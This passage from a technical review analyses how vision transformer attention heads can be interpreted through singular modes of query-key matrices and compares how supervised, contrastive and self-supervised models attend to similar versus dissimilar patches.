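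Angles between queries are no more reliable. A pure fish token and a pure grass token have queries at right angles in the original coordinates, but at 45 degrees after the change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the model, if it changes when the network's function doesn't. This rules out angles and lengths measured among queries or keys, but not angles in the residual stream, because a change of basis inside the head doesn't affect those.

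*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends the invariance to bias terms, provided that they change along with the weights. The direction $W_K^\top b_Q$ is therefore as well defined as any mode, and a researcher could interpret it in the same way. This direction carries a head's general preference for certain tokens, which is missing from the query-key matrix.

The modes still depend on how we measure lengths and angles between tokens. Layer normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain and adding a learned offset. If we double the gain and offset of one coordinate and halve the weights that read it, the network computes the same function, but the query-key matrix changes, and generally so do its singular vectors. Pan and colleagues take their tokens after normalisation, so this ambiguity affects their modes. Absorbing the gains into the weights before the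 decomposition would remove it. The ambiguity matters most when comparing models, because each training run produces its own gains.

One query-key matrix per head is enough for the supervised, CLIP, MoCo v3, DINO and DINOv2 models in the main comparisons, because they add position embeddings to the tokens at the start. Some newer transformers instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) explains that the query-key matrix in these models changes with the distance between two tokens. Only rotations and rescalings within separate two-dimensional planes then leave every score unchanged, and a single set of modes describes the head at only one distance.

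### Reading a mode from images

A singular mode is a pair of lists of 768 numbers, so we have to interpret it using the images that activate it strongly. Pan and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for these images. For each image, they projected the normalised tokens onto $u_n$ to get a query map and onto $v_n$ to get a key map. They then ranked the images by the product of the two maps' highest values and displayed the top eight. Red marks the query map and cyan the key map, so areas where they overlap appear white. The red regions attend to the cyan regions, so information flows from cyan to red.

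Their main examples come from DINO, the self-distilled model, with 16-pixel patches:

| Layer, head and mode | Query map | Key map |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 4, mode 1 | An animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| Layer 7, head 7, mode 9 | Lower part of a car | Upper part of the car, and wheels |
| Layer 8, head 9, mode 2 | A fish or other thing in someone's hand | The person |
| Layer 10, head 10, mode 1 | Background | Food |

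Modes in early layers usually respond to colour, texture or position, while those in later layers respond more often to object parts and whole objects. When the two directions of a mode are similar, the red and cyan regions largely coincide. Pan and colleagues use the similarity between the directions to compare how much tokens in different models attend to others like themselves. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* builds on the same decomposition to separate content from position. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the other half of the head, using CLIP's value-output matrices.

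A mode has no fixed sign. Reversing both $u_n$ and $v_n$ leaves $\sigma_n u_n v_n^\top$ unchanged, so the software that computes the decomposition picks one version arbitrarily. Reversing only one of them would change the sign of the score. Since two negative components also multiply to a positive number, each mode can hold two links. If fish tokens lie along $+u_n$ and car tokens along $-u_n$, the same mode could make fish attend to people and cars attend to road, provided that people tokens lie along $+v_n$ and road tokens along $-v_n$. It would also lower the attention scores from fish to road. Pan and colleagues therefore also count the opposite of each singular vector as a feature direction. Ranking by the two highest values finds only one of the links, and finding the other would require searching for the lowest values.

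The names that people give to modes are less certain than the algebra. The top eight images show only a mode's strongest responses, and on ordinary images it may respond weakly to many other things. The top images also depend on what the dataset contains. ImageNet has many photographs of anglers holding up a fish, so a key direction that responds to hands, or just to bare skin, would have much the same top images as one that responds to people. Pan and colleagues didn't remove or alter modes to see what changed. They suggest that a fish token that attends to a person may gain the attribute of being held, but that depends on the value-output matrix, which they didn't analyse.

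There is better evidence that single directions within a head have separate functions, but it comes from language models. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposed weight matrices that include the bias terms and found, in one head, separate directions for distinguishing meanings, for marking which entity is important and for the start of a sequence. In a ViT, a label for a whole head, such as "attends to the object", could hide a similar mixture of functions.

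### How a singular vector can blend two features

The fish example worked because its features were at right angles. Singular vectors always are, but features don't have to be. Suppose a head links cats to sofas and dogs to lawns with equal strength:

$$M = a_{\text{cat}}\, b_{\text{sofa}}^\top + a_{\text{dog}}\, b_{\text{lawn}}^\top .$$

All four vectors have length 1. The sofa and lawn features are orthogonal, but cats and dogs have a good deal in common, so let their features have a cosine of 0.6. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of $M^\top M$, which in the sofa and lawn coordinates is

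$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values are 1.265 and 0.632. The top key vector is $(b_{\text{sofa}} + b_{\text{lawn}})/\sqrt{2}$, an equal blend of sofa and lawn, and its query vector is an equal blend of cat and dog. The weaker mode links "cat minus dog" to "sofa minus lawn". Neither mode contains either of the links that we put in, even though the two modes together reproduce every score. For a pure cat token, the contributions are:

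| | Score for sofa | Score for lawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger mode | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weaker mode | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The top images for the stronger mode would show pets on sofas and on lawns, and a researcher might reasonably name it "pets attend to what they are lying on". The weights alone don't rule this out, because the same matrix can be written as two links between specific things or as one general link plus a correction. Choosing between these takes some knowledge of which features the model's tokens contain.

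Unequal strengths reduce the problem. If the cat-to-sofa link is three times as strong as the dog-to-lawn link, the top key vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the sofa feature, and the top query vector is almost exactly the cat feature. The weaker mode's key vector also has a cosine of 0.98 with lawn, but its query vector has a cosine of only 0.77 with dog, because it has to be orthogonal to the top query vector and is therefore nearly orthogonal to cat. When two links have exactly the same strength, the decomposition is not unique even if all the features are orthogonal, because any rotation of the two modes into each other is equally valid.

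### When alignment should hold

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked under what conditions singular vectors match features. They began with a toy model in which they could observe the features directly. Each token is a sum of a few features, which are learned vectors. The model has to recover which features went into a token, and at the same time an attention head has to learn to attend whenever the attending token contains one feature of a particular pair and the attended token contains the other.

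The simplest run had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to respond to a single pair. After training, its query-key matrix had one large singular value, and that mode's two directions matched the two features in the pair. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to learn 20 pairs, and each aligned with its own mode. The features also moved during training, and those the head used became orthogonal to one another. However, Franco and colleagues gave every pair a different target strength, so their experiments avoid the kind of tie that blended sofa and lawn.

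Their first theorem covers a head that has to respond to one pair, $x_1$ in the query token and $y_1$ in the key token, when the features are fixed. The trained matrix has a single mode, with directions

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1 .$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all features that can occur in the query token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for the key token. Multiplying by the inverse tilts the direction away from other features that overlap with the one the head needs. If cat and dog are the only two features in a plane and have a cosine of 0.6, the query direction for cat is orthogonal to dog and has a cosine of 0.8 with cat.

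A singular vector is therefore better understood as a detector for a feature than as the feature itself. Yao and colleagues similarly distinguish between a direction used to read a property from a representation and one that changes the property when added to the representation. Both have the same number of components, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so treating them as the same thing requires choosing a geometry. In the toy model, Franco and colleagues got closer to the true features by multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, which undoes the tilt. However, this multiplication doesn't separate blended features. If a head learned such detectors for both cats and dogs, the two detectors would have a cosine of $-0.6$, and if they were equally strong, the top key vector would be "sofa minus lawn".

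The match is exact when the features spread evenly in all directions, so that $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity. A second theorem allows small departures from this. Let $\lVert E_X \rVert$ and $\lVert E_Y \rVert$ measure how uneven the two sets of features are, with zero for perfectly even ones, and let

$$\tau = 4\lVert E_X\rVert\,\lVert E_Y\rVert + 2\lVert E_X\rVert + 2\lVert E_Y\rVert .$$

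If both measures are below 1/2 and $\tau < 1$, the sine of the angle between a feature and its singular vector is less than $\tau/(1-\tau)$. When both measures are 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. When both exceed about 0.11, the bound is greater than 1 and no longer limits the angle.

Real features seem to be far more uneven than this. Franco and colleagues used the entries of sparse dictionaries as stand-ins for the features of GPT-2, a language model, and measured values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. The theorem guarantees nothing at that level, so they tested the toy model across roughly the same range with the features frozen. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range. This is encouraging, but the setup favoured alignment because the features that the head had to use were orthogonal before the experimenters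 distorted the space.

The third theorem shows that when features can move, a penalty on interference pushes a second pair of features to become orthogonal to the first. In the toy model, this penalty comes from having to reconstruct the features in each token. Supervised ViTs, CLIP and MoCo v3 have no reconstruction loss. Their training may well penalise overlapping features too, but the theorem doesn't show this.

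For vision models, the closest evidence on this condition comes from DINOv2. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) learned a sparse dictionary of 32,000 concepts from the model's final tokens. Most entries were nearly orthogonal, but some formed small clusters of similar entries, and overall the entries overlapped more than random directions would. If heads use features like these, blending should occur mainly within the clusters, so two breeds of dog would be more likely to be confused than a dog and a lawn.

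A head of dimension 64 can't give separate modes to more than 64 feature pairs. In toy runs with more pairs than the head's dimension, the pairs with the lowest target scores shared the weakest mode, while most of the other modes still matched a single pair. Weak modes may therefore be harder to interpret than strong ones.

### A test for models whose features are unknown

In a real model nobody has a list of the true features, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment instead. If modes match features and only a few relevant features are present in two tokens, then only a few modes should account for the attention between them. The test uses relative attention, the score of one key token minus the average score of the others, which removes any constant that the softmax would ignore. Suppose mode $n$ contributes $c_n$ to the relative attention. The measure of concentration is

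$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } |c_n|)^2}{\text{mean of } c_n^2},$$

which is 1 when all modes contribute equally and $1/N$ when only one of $N$ modes contributes.

They applied the test to two language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, in heads that earlier work had identified as important for a task about names. For example, the model reads a sentence in which Simon decides to give something away, and has to continue it with the other person's name. In Pythia, the contributions became concentrated during training, and by the end one to four modes were typically enough to account for the relative attention. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The Pythia results come from a single prompt, while those for GPT-2 average over 128 prompts and also show small numbers of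 modes in most cases.

In several Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from modes with some of the smallest singular values. The common practices of looking at the top few modes or weighting an average by singular value could therefore mislead studies of ViTs. Pan and colleagues weight by singular value when they compare models, assuming that modes with larger singular values influence the score more. It is safer to rank modes by their contribution on actual images, as Pan and colleagues did for a photograph of a dog.

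A head can also pass the test when its modes blend features. In the cat and dog example, the 0.4 difference between the cat's scores for sofa and lawn comes entirely from the weaker mode. The decomposition is as concentrated as it can be, yet that mode represents "cat minus dog" attending to "sofa minus lawn". A random rotation would usually spread the 0.4 over both modes, so the control wouldn't reveal the blend either. Concentration is good evidence that the singular vectors are special directions for the head, but weaker evidence that each one is a single feature. Franco and colleagues did not test any vision model, so for ViTs the case for alignment depends on the theory and on how readily people can interpret the images.

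### Contrastive covariances

A researcher can also begin with a meaning and look for the part of the head that uses it, rather than decomposing the weights first and then looking for meanings. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. "Contrastive" here refers to the analysis, which compares two sets of keys, and not to contrastive training. The method would apply equally to a supervised model.

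The method starts from a property that a query and a key may share, such as both concerning fruit. The researcher collects many queries $q$, each with one key $k^+$ that matches it on this property and one key $k^-$ that doesn't, and keeps everything else about the two keys as similar as possible. Averaging the products of queries and keys gives a matrix for the matching pairs and another for the non-matching pairs, and the next step is to subtract them:

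$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,(k^{+})^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,(k^{-})^\top\right].$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in query space and key space that carry the property. Lee and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the property occupies by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

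The final step is an intervention that swaps the parts of two keys that lie in the recovered subspace, one from the token the head attends to and one from another token, and checks whether attention moves from the first token to the second. In a toy head with two known properties, swapping both subspaces moved all the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The method also recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the properties shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong.

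Lee and colleagues then studied two large language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, in which some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For five categories in Llama, including fruits, animals and vehicles, each $\Delta C$ had rank 1. Swapping the resulting five-dimensional subspace shifted some, but not all, of the attention from one category to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, so the heads must also use other features. In heads that match an object to the box containing it, the order of the object-box pairs took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and the identity of the object took up 9 or 10.

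The rank of 1 for categories may partly result from the experiment's design. When the requested category is fixed and the queries vary little, $\Delta C$ is close to the outer product of the average query and the difference between the two average keys, and an outer product of two vectors always has rank 1. The rank is therefore weak evidence that the head represents "fruit" in only one dimension. The swaps are more informative because they show that the recovered directions affect attention.

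The arbitrary coordinates inside the head matter here too, because $\Delta C$ combines queries and keys rather than tokens. A change of basis in the head preserves the rank of $\Delta C$ and transforms its subspaces accordingly, but it changes the individual singular vectors and the singular values, and therefore the 99% count. It also changes the swap, which uses a perpendicular projection and so depends on the angles between keys. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, the exact amount of attention that moves is partly a property of the parameters.

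The method is useful for comparing ViTs because the experimenter can run the same test on both models. Using the same photographs with labelled object parts for a supervised model and MoCo v3, the experimenter could take tokens on car wheels as queries, tokens on windows as one set of keys, and tokens on the road as the other. But this only tests links that the experimenter has thought of, and two models could agree on all of them and differ on everything else. Lee and colleagues did not examine vision models, and neither their study nor those of Pan and Franco match attention directions between a supervised and a contrastive ViT.

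### Concepts as regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, or at least to a flat subspace, and that a token has more of the concept the further it extends that way. Fel and colleagues question this with their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which tokens are sums of mixtures of landmarks called archetypes. A token on a brown rabbit might combine points near "rabbit" in a region for animals, "brown" in a region for colours, and "fluffy" in a region for textures. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a landmark, or the region around a few landmarks, and a token has the concept if it lies close by.

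Formally, each region $P_i$ is the convex hull of a set of archetypes, meaning all their weighted averages with positive weights that sum to one. The hypothesis says that the set $X$ of tokens in a layer is the Minkowski sum

$$X = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m ,$$

the set of all points obtained by choosing one point from each region and adding them up. The Minkowski sum of two line segments with different directions, for example, is a parallelogram. The hypothesis also requires that only a few regions contribute to any given token.

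The motivation for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. The output of a head is a weighted average of its value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a point in the Minkowski sum of the hulls. This argument is correct but doesn't fully establish the hypothesis, which needs archetypes that stay fixed across images, because the value vectors change with every image. The tokens also contain what earlier layers and the feedforward steps have added.

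Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and it comes only from DINOv2. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed that image's tokens at least as well as the large sparse dictionary did, and the archetypes tended to be active in groups. They also found that straight lines between two tokens leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay within it. They take this last result as support, but it fits the formal definition a bit awkwardly, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result makes more sense if different tokens draw on different regions with gaps between them.

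If the hypothesis is right, the decomposition into singular modes remains exact, because the score is bilinear whatever shape the tokens form, but the modes need a different interpretation. The images with the largest projection onto a singular vector show the tokens at the far edge of the set. These tokens would often be close to an archetype, so the top images could still reveal a real concept, but they would never reveal one in the middle of the set. For instance, if brown tokens lie between red, black and yellow ones, no direction has its largest projection on brown, and searching for the strongest images would miss it however many modes we looked at.

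Regions would be hard to recover from the tokens alone, because different sets of regions can add up to the same shape. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest that attention weights and the outputs of individual heads might resolve it.

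## Attention to similar and to dissimilar patches under each objective

Pan and colleagues distinguish grouping, in which tokens attend to similar tokens, from contextualisation, in which they attend to dissimilar ones. They measured the balance between the two in 16 models from six families: the original supervised ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA. I-JEPA is self-supervised and predicts a network's features for hidden regions instead of their pixels. The study doesn't include MoCo v3, so CLIP is the only contrastive family. All the measurements are summary statistics.

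### Images with an odd one out

One measurement uses attention maps alone. Each of the 2,001 images in the Odd-One-Out dataset shows a group of similar objects (the distractors) and one object that stands out (the target), such as a red apple among green ones. In every head and layer, Pan and colleagues took the attention maps of one patch on the target and one on the distractors, then added up the weight each map put on the target, the distractors and the background.

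Write $TD$ for the weight that the target patch gives to the distractors, $DB$ for the weight that the distractor patch gives to the background, and so on. The three averages are

$$\text{same} = \frac{TT + DD}{2}, \qquad \text{different} = \frac{TD + DT}{2}, \qquad \text{background} = \frac{TB + DB}{2}.$$

In most of the models, the early layers attend mainly to the same kind of object, and attention to the background and to the other kind of object grows with depth. In an earlier version of the study, Pan and colleagues compared 12 models from four families and reported that the background received more attention than the same kind of object in the last few layers.

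The background result is hard to interpret because the background is usually large. Suppose the target covers 2% of an image, the distractors 30% and the background 68%. A head that spreads its attention evenly then scores 0.16 for "same", 0.16 for "different" and 0.68 for the background, even though it doesn't favour background patches. Artifact tokens could also raise the background score, since some of the attention to background in late layers may be attention to the image summaries these tokens store.

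The difference between the first two averages is more informative:

$$\text{same} - \text{different} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(TT - DT) + (DD - TD)\right].$$

Each bracket compares the weight that the two patches give to one region, so the difference is zero whenever their attention maps are identical, regardless of the regions' sizes or where the artifacts are. This difference would also test the theory of Huang and colleagues, which predicts that contrastive training makes all patches attend to the same area. Pan and colleagues plot the three averages separately and don't report the difference.

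### The cosine between query and key directions

Another measurement uses only the weights. For each mode of a head, Pan and colleagues took the cosine between the query direction $u_n$ and the key direction $v_n$, and averaged these cosines using the singular values as weights:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n \,(u_n \cdot v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}.$$

A value of 1 means that every mode links a direction to itself. The invented head from the previous section has a fish-to-person mode of strength 3 and a grass-to-grass mode of strength 1. Fish and person are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, while the cosine of grass with itself is 1. The average is

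$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{3 + 1} = 0.25 ,$$

so a quarter of the head's total strength links like to like and the rest links a feature to an unrelated one. However, a head in which every mode has a cosine of 0.25 would get the same score. A score of 0 is ambiguous too. It could come from modes that all link unrelated features, or from one mode that draws grass to grass and an equally strong one that pushes fish away from fish.

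The numerator equals the trace of the query-key matrix $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries, because the trace of $u_n v_n^\top$ is $u_n \cdot v_n$. This has two useful consequences. The average depends only on $M$, so it is still well defined when singular vectors blend features or when two modes have equal strength. It also has a simple meaning in terms of scores. If $x$ and $y$ are independent random tokens of length 1, spread evenly over all $d$ directions, then

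$$\mathbb{E}\left[x^\top M x\right] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[x^\top M y\right] = 0 .$$

A positive average therefore means that a token typically scores higher with a copy of itself than with an unrelated token.

Pan and colleagues found that the average cosine is high in early layers and tends to fall with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* also describes a fall towards zero in a supervised ViT and in DINOv2.

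A high cosine may not mean that tokens attend to similar content. Tokens also contain position, so a head can have aligned modes just because it attends to nearby patches. Such a head would also do well on the Odd-One-Out images, because the patches next to an apple patch usually show the same apple.

### Correcting for anisotropy

Real tokens are spread unevenly over directions, a property called anisotropy. Pan and colleagues compared the centre tokens of different ImageNet images and found that the average cosine similarity was positive in every model. Even unrelated tokens are therefore somewhat alike, so a head can favour "similar" directions without distinguishing one thing from another.

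The correction subtracts the average cosine between tokens from the average cosine between query and key directions. To use invented numbers, if a layer scores 0.25 and the model's tokens have an average cosine of 0.20, the corrected score is 0.05. After the correction, the score still declines with depth, but the preference for similar tokens is weaker.

The correction is fairly rough. The centre tokens of two images share their position, which probably raises their cosine, and the subtraction treats similarity between tokens and similarity between weight directions as the same kind of quantity. Splitting each token into the average token $m$ and a remainder $c$ shows what anisotropy does to attention:

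$$x_i^\top M x_j = x_i^\top M m \;+\; m^\top M c_j \;+\; c_i^\top M c_j .$$

The first term is the same for every attended token $j$, so the softmax cancels it. The second is a preference for certain tokens that doesn't depend on which token is attending. Only the third compares what is distinctive about the two tokens. A mode with both directions along $m$ has a cosine of 1 but contributes almost nothing to the third term. Removing $m$'s direction from $M$ before calculating the cosines would exclude such modes.

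### Whether both directions pick the same object

The remaining measurement connects the modes to objects in ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each mode, Pan and colleagues found the five images that produced the most attention. In each image they identified the object with the strongest response to the query direction, relative to its area, and did the same for the key direction. They then calculated how often the object was the same for both directions, again giving stronger modes more weight.

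This probability is higher in early layers than in late ones, though it varies considerably between models. It broadly agrees with the cosines, but the two measurements can disagree for individual modes. For example, when the lower part of a car attends to its wheels, the two directions may be nearly orthogonal even though both match parts of the same car. A low cosine shows that a mode relates different features, which can still belong to one object.

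The method also uses only the images where a mode responds most strongly, so two models with equal probabilities could behave differently on ordinary scenes.

### Which models turn back towards similar tokens

The early layers behave alike under all the objectives, but the last few do not. In some models the average cosine falls and then rises again, so attention returns towards similar tokens. (One line in the paper's list of contributions has "dissimilar" here, which conflicts with the results and seems to be a slip.)

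| Model | Training target | Average cosine in the last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, except the largest | Class labels | No late rise |
| Largest supervised ViTs | Class labels | Rises again |
| DeiT | Class labels, with a teacher's predictions | Rises again |
| CLIP | Matching captions | Not among the models reported to rise |
| DINO | A teacher's output for another view | Rises again |
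| SimMIM, pre-trained | Missing pixels | Rises again |
| SimMIM, fine-tuned | Missing pixels, then class labels | Falls |
| I-JEPA encoder | Features of hidden regions | No late rise |

CLIP is the most important model for comparing supervised and contrastive training, but there is little evidence about it. Pan and colleagues plot its curves but don't mention it when they discuss exceptions to the general trend, which suggests that CLIP follows the trend and so resembles an ordinary supervised ViT. The earlier version of their paper, based on ViT, DeiT, DINO and CLIP, also describes a decline with depth and names no exceptions. But it omits the late rises in DINO and DeiT that the later version describes, so the lack of any mention of CLIP as an exception is weak evidence that CLIP follows the trend.

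The late rise doesn't separate supervised models from the others, because it occurs in some models trained on labels and is absent from some trained without them. If CLIP follows the general trend, it is closer to a standard supervised ViT on this measure than DeiT is, even though DeiT is also trained on labels.

### Fine-tuning SimMIM on class labels

The SimMIM comparison is closer to an experiment than those between the other checkpoints, because Pan and colleagues examined SimMIM before and after fine-tuning for ImageNet classification. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the original and starts from its weights, so the main difference between them is the training on labels.

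Before fine-tuning, late layers give increasing attention to the same kind of object in the Odd-One-Out images, and the average cosine, which is measured on the weights, rises in the last few layers. Both increases disappear after fine-tuning. The change is more likely to be real because the two measurements agree.

This is good evidence that classification training can make late layers attend less to similar tokens. However, the fine-tuned model has also had more training, so the test isn't fully controlled. A proper control would continue training on the pixel objective for the same number of steps. The result also comes from only one model.

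The experiment doesn't establish whether contrastive models attend to similar or dissimilar patches, because SimMIM has no contrastive loss. The model is pretrained on reconstruction and fine-tuned for classification, and contrastive training could resemble either. Reconstruction models may also be unusual. Pan and colleagues connect SimMIM's tendency to attend to similar tokens in late layers with earlier evidence that its attention is unusually local, and Walmer and colleagues found short-range heads up to the last layer in other reconstruction models but not in MoCo v3 or CLIP. Fine-tuning might therefore have removed a tendency that contrastive models never had.

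A more direct test would be to fine-tune MoCo v3 on class labels and compare it with a copy that continued contrastive training on the same images for just as long. If the late layers of the two models stayed alike, that would suggest the two objectives lead to a similar balance. If they diverged, the objective would be the likely cause.

### Does the training objective explain the late layers?

Pan and colleagues hypothesise that the last layers differ because they are closest to the training target. They suggest that self-supervised objectives such as filling in hidden patches favour attention to similar tokens because tokens must be consistent with each other, while classification favours attention to dissimilar tokens because it requires information from different aspects of a scene.

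This explanation fits SimMIM well, both before and after fine-tuning, and it also fits ordinary supervised ViTs. It fits DINO less well than it first appears to, because DINO's loss uses only the class token and sets no target for individual patches. Something in DINO's training may still make patches consistent indirectly.

DeiT is harder to explain by its training objective, because it trains on class labels but attention in its late layers shifts back towards similar tokens. Pan and colleagues point to distillation as the reason. But the teacher's predictions concern the class of the whole image, so it is unclear why they would require more consistency between patches than ordinary labels do. Distillation also can't explain why the largest supervised ViTs show the same shift. Size or depth might matter as much as the objective.

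I-JEPA is an exception in the other direction. It is self-supervised and predicts features of hidden regions, so the hypothesis suggests a late rise, but its encoder doesn't have one. Pan and colleagues suggest that I-JEPA may behave like a classification model, since a simple linear classifier performs very well on its features. But DINO's features also support good classification, and DINO does have the late rise. Their second explanation is more convincing. I-JEPA has a separate transformer, the predictor, between the encoder and the target, and they found that the predictor's average cosine is high overall. This matches the idea that layers near the target show the objective's influence, though they looked at the predictor only after finding that the encoder didn't fit the hypothesis.

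The architecture is another reason to interpret the last layer cautiously. In the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINO, the loss depends only on the class token's output, so attention from one patch to another in the last layer does not affect it. Training therefore shapes that layer's query weights only through the class token's queries. What patches attend to there is a by-product, and the layer's average cosine reflects what the class token has learned to attend to more than how patches relate to each other. In SimMIM before fine-tuning, the loss depends on patch outputs, so patch-to-patch attention in the last layer does affect it.

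When comparing objectives, it would be safer to leave out the last layer of every model and check whether the late rise remains.

### Modes chosen by eye

The averages don't show what the dissimilar tokens are, so Pan and colleagues also looked at individual modes. They give examples for a supervised ViT-B/16, DINO, a distilled DeiT and CLIP. Their opening illustration shows one layer 8 mode each from the supervised ViT and DINO, and they consider both interpretable. In the text, they describe only DINO modes, including the four in the previous section. The car and face modes relate parts of one object, the fish mode relates two objects, and the food mode relates an object to its background. In another mode, from the earlier version of the study, a kettle attends to what is behind it. For the photograph of a dog, DINO's late modes represented parts of a dog and a hand with an animal.

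These examples make it plausible that the fall in cosine reflects meaningful relations and not just noise. But Pan and colleagues chose many of them by eye, to show variety, and didn't estimate what proportion of all modes a person could interpret. They also didn't match modes between models, so although both the supervised ViT and CLIP have interpretable modes, we don't know whether any particular mode of the supervised ViT has a counterpart in CLIP. With thousands of modes in each network, similar-looking examples would be easy to find even if most modes had no counterpart.

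### Key-key attention in CLIP

Work on image segmentation offers a different test, because it changes CLIP's attention and measures the effect. The task is to label each part of an image with one of several class names given as text. CLIP can attempt this without further training by comparing each final patch token with the text vectors, but it does badly. Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, changed only its last layer. One of their changes replaces the product of queries and keys with a product of keys and keys:

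$$s_{ij} = k_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top \left(W_K^\top W_K\right) x_j .$$

They reason that a query represents what a patch looks for, while a key represents what it is, and that segmentation depends on what each patch is. Using keys in place of queries gives the matrix $W_K^\top W_K$, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The query and key directions of each mode are therefore identical, and the average cosine is exactly 1.

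The table below gives results for CLIP with 16-pixel patches. Each score is intersection over union, averaged over the classes and then over the eight benchmarks that Hajimiri and colleagues report.

| Change to the last layer | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6 |
| Key-key attention | 25.4 |
| Attention to neighbouring patches only | 25.9 |
| Key-key attention with extra weight on neighbours | 27.9 |
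| Original attention, without the feedforward step and skip connection | 29.7 |
| Key-key attention with extra weight on neighbours, without the feedforward step and skip connection | 39.4 |

Key-key attention nearly doubles the score, which suggests that CLIP's last layer usually makes a patch harder to label by mixing in other information. This is consistent with CLIP showing the general shift of attention away from similar patches. It also fits the argument about the last layer, because CLIP's training did not require these patch outputs to be useful.

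Given the other rows, this is weak evidence about similarity in particular. Attention to neighbours uses a fixed window around each patch and ignores the image's content, yet it does slightly better on average than key-key attention and scores higher on five of the eight benchmarks. Keeping the original query-key attention but removing other parts of the layer improves segmentation even more, so the learned query-key interaction can't be the only cause of CLIP's poor segmentation.

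Key-key attention doesn't guarantee that a patch attends mainly to patches like itself, either. If one patch has the key $(1, 0)$ and another has $(3, 1)$, the first patch scores 1 with itself and 3 with the other. Hajimiri and colleagues raise this problem for a related method, in which a patch with an unusually long key can attract attention from all the others. The average cosine has the same problem as a measure of grouping, because it describes the directions a head compares but ignores the size of the tokens' components along them.

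Hajimiri and colleagues tested only CLIP, so it remains unknown whether key-key attention would improve a supervised ViT's patch tokens as much. They also found that attending to neighbouring patches helps, but it is unclear whether those patches are useful because their content is similar or merely because they are close. Separating these two explanations requires splitting each token into a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on the image.

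## Separating content from position in attention

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* presents a method (BFD) that splits each token into a part that depends only on its position and a part that depends on the image, then measures how much each part contributes to the attention scores. The split adapts a technique that *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) used on language models. The rest of the method builds on the singular modes of Pan and colleagues. BFD produces summary statistics and doesn't match modes or concepts between models.

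### Three parts of a token

Write $x_p(I)$ for the token at position $p$ in image $I$, in a given layer. BFD passes many images through the network and uses averages to split each token into three parts:

$$x_p(I) = m + a_p + r_p(I),$$

$$m = \mathbb{E}_{I,p}\left[x_p(I)\right], \qquad a_p = \mathbb{E}_I\left[x_p(I)\right] - m, \qquad r_p(I) = x_p(I) - m - a_p .$$

The layer mean $m$ is the same for all tokens. The positional part $a_p$ is the average token at position $p$ minus the layer mean. The content remainder $r_p(I)$ is what is left of the token after subtracting both.

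In an invented example, a layer has two positions (top and bottom) and receives two images. Each token has two coordinates, the first for height in the frame and the second for fur.

| Token | Whole token | Layer mean | Positional part | Content remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, top | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Image 1, bottom | (0, 4) | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Image 2, top | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
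| Image 2, bottom | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |

The average top token is (2, 1), so its positional part is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). The three parts are orthogonal on average, so their mean squared lengths (5, 2 and 1) add up to 8, the mean squared length of the whole tokens.

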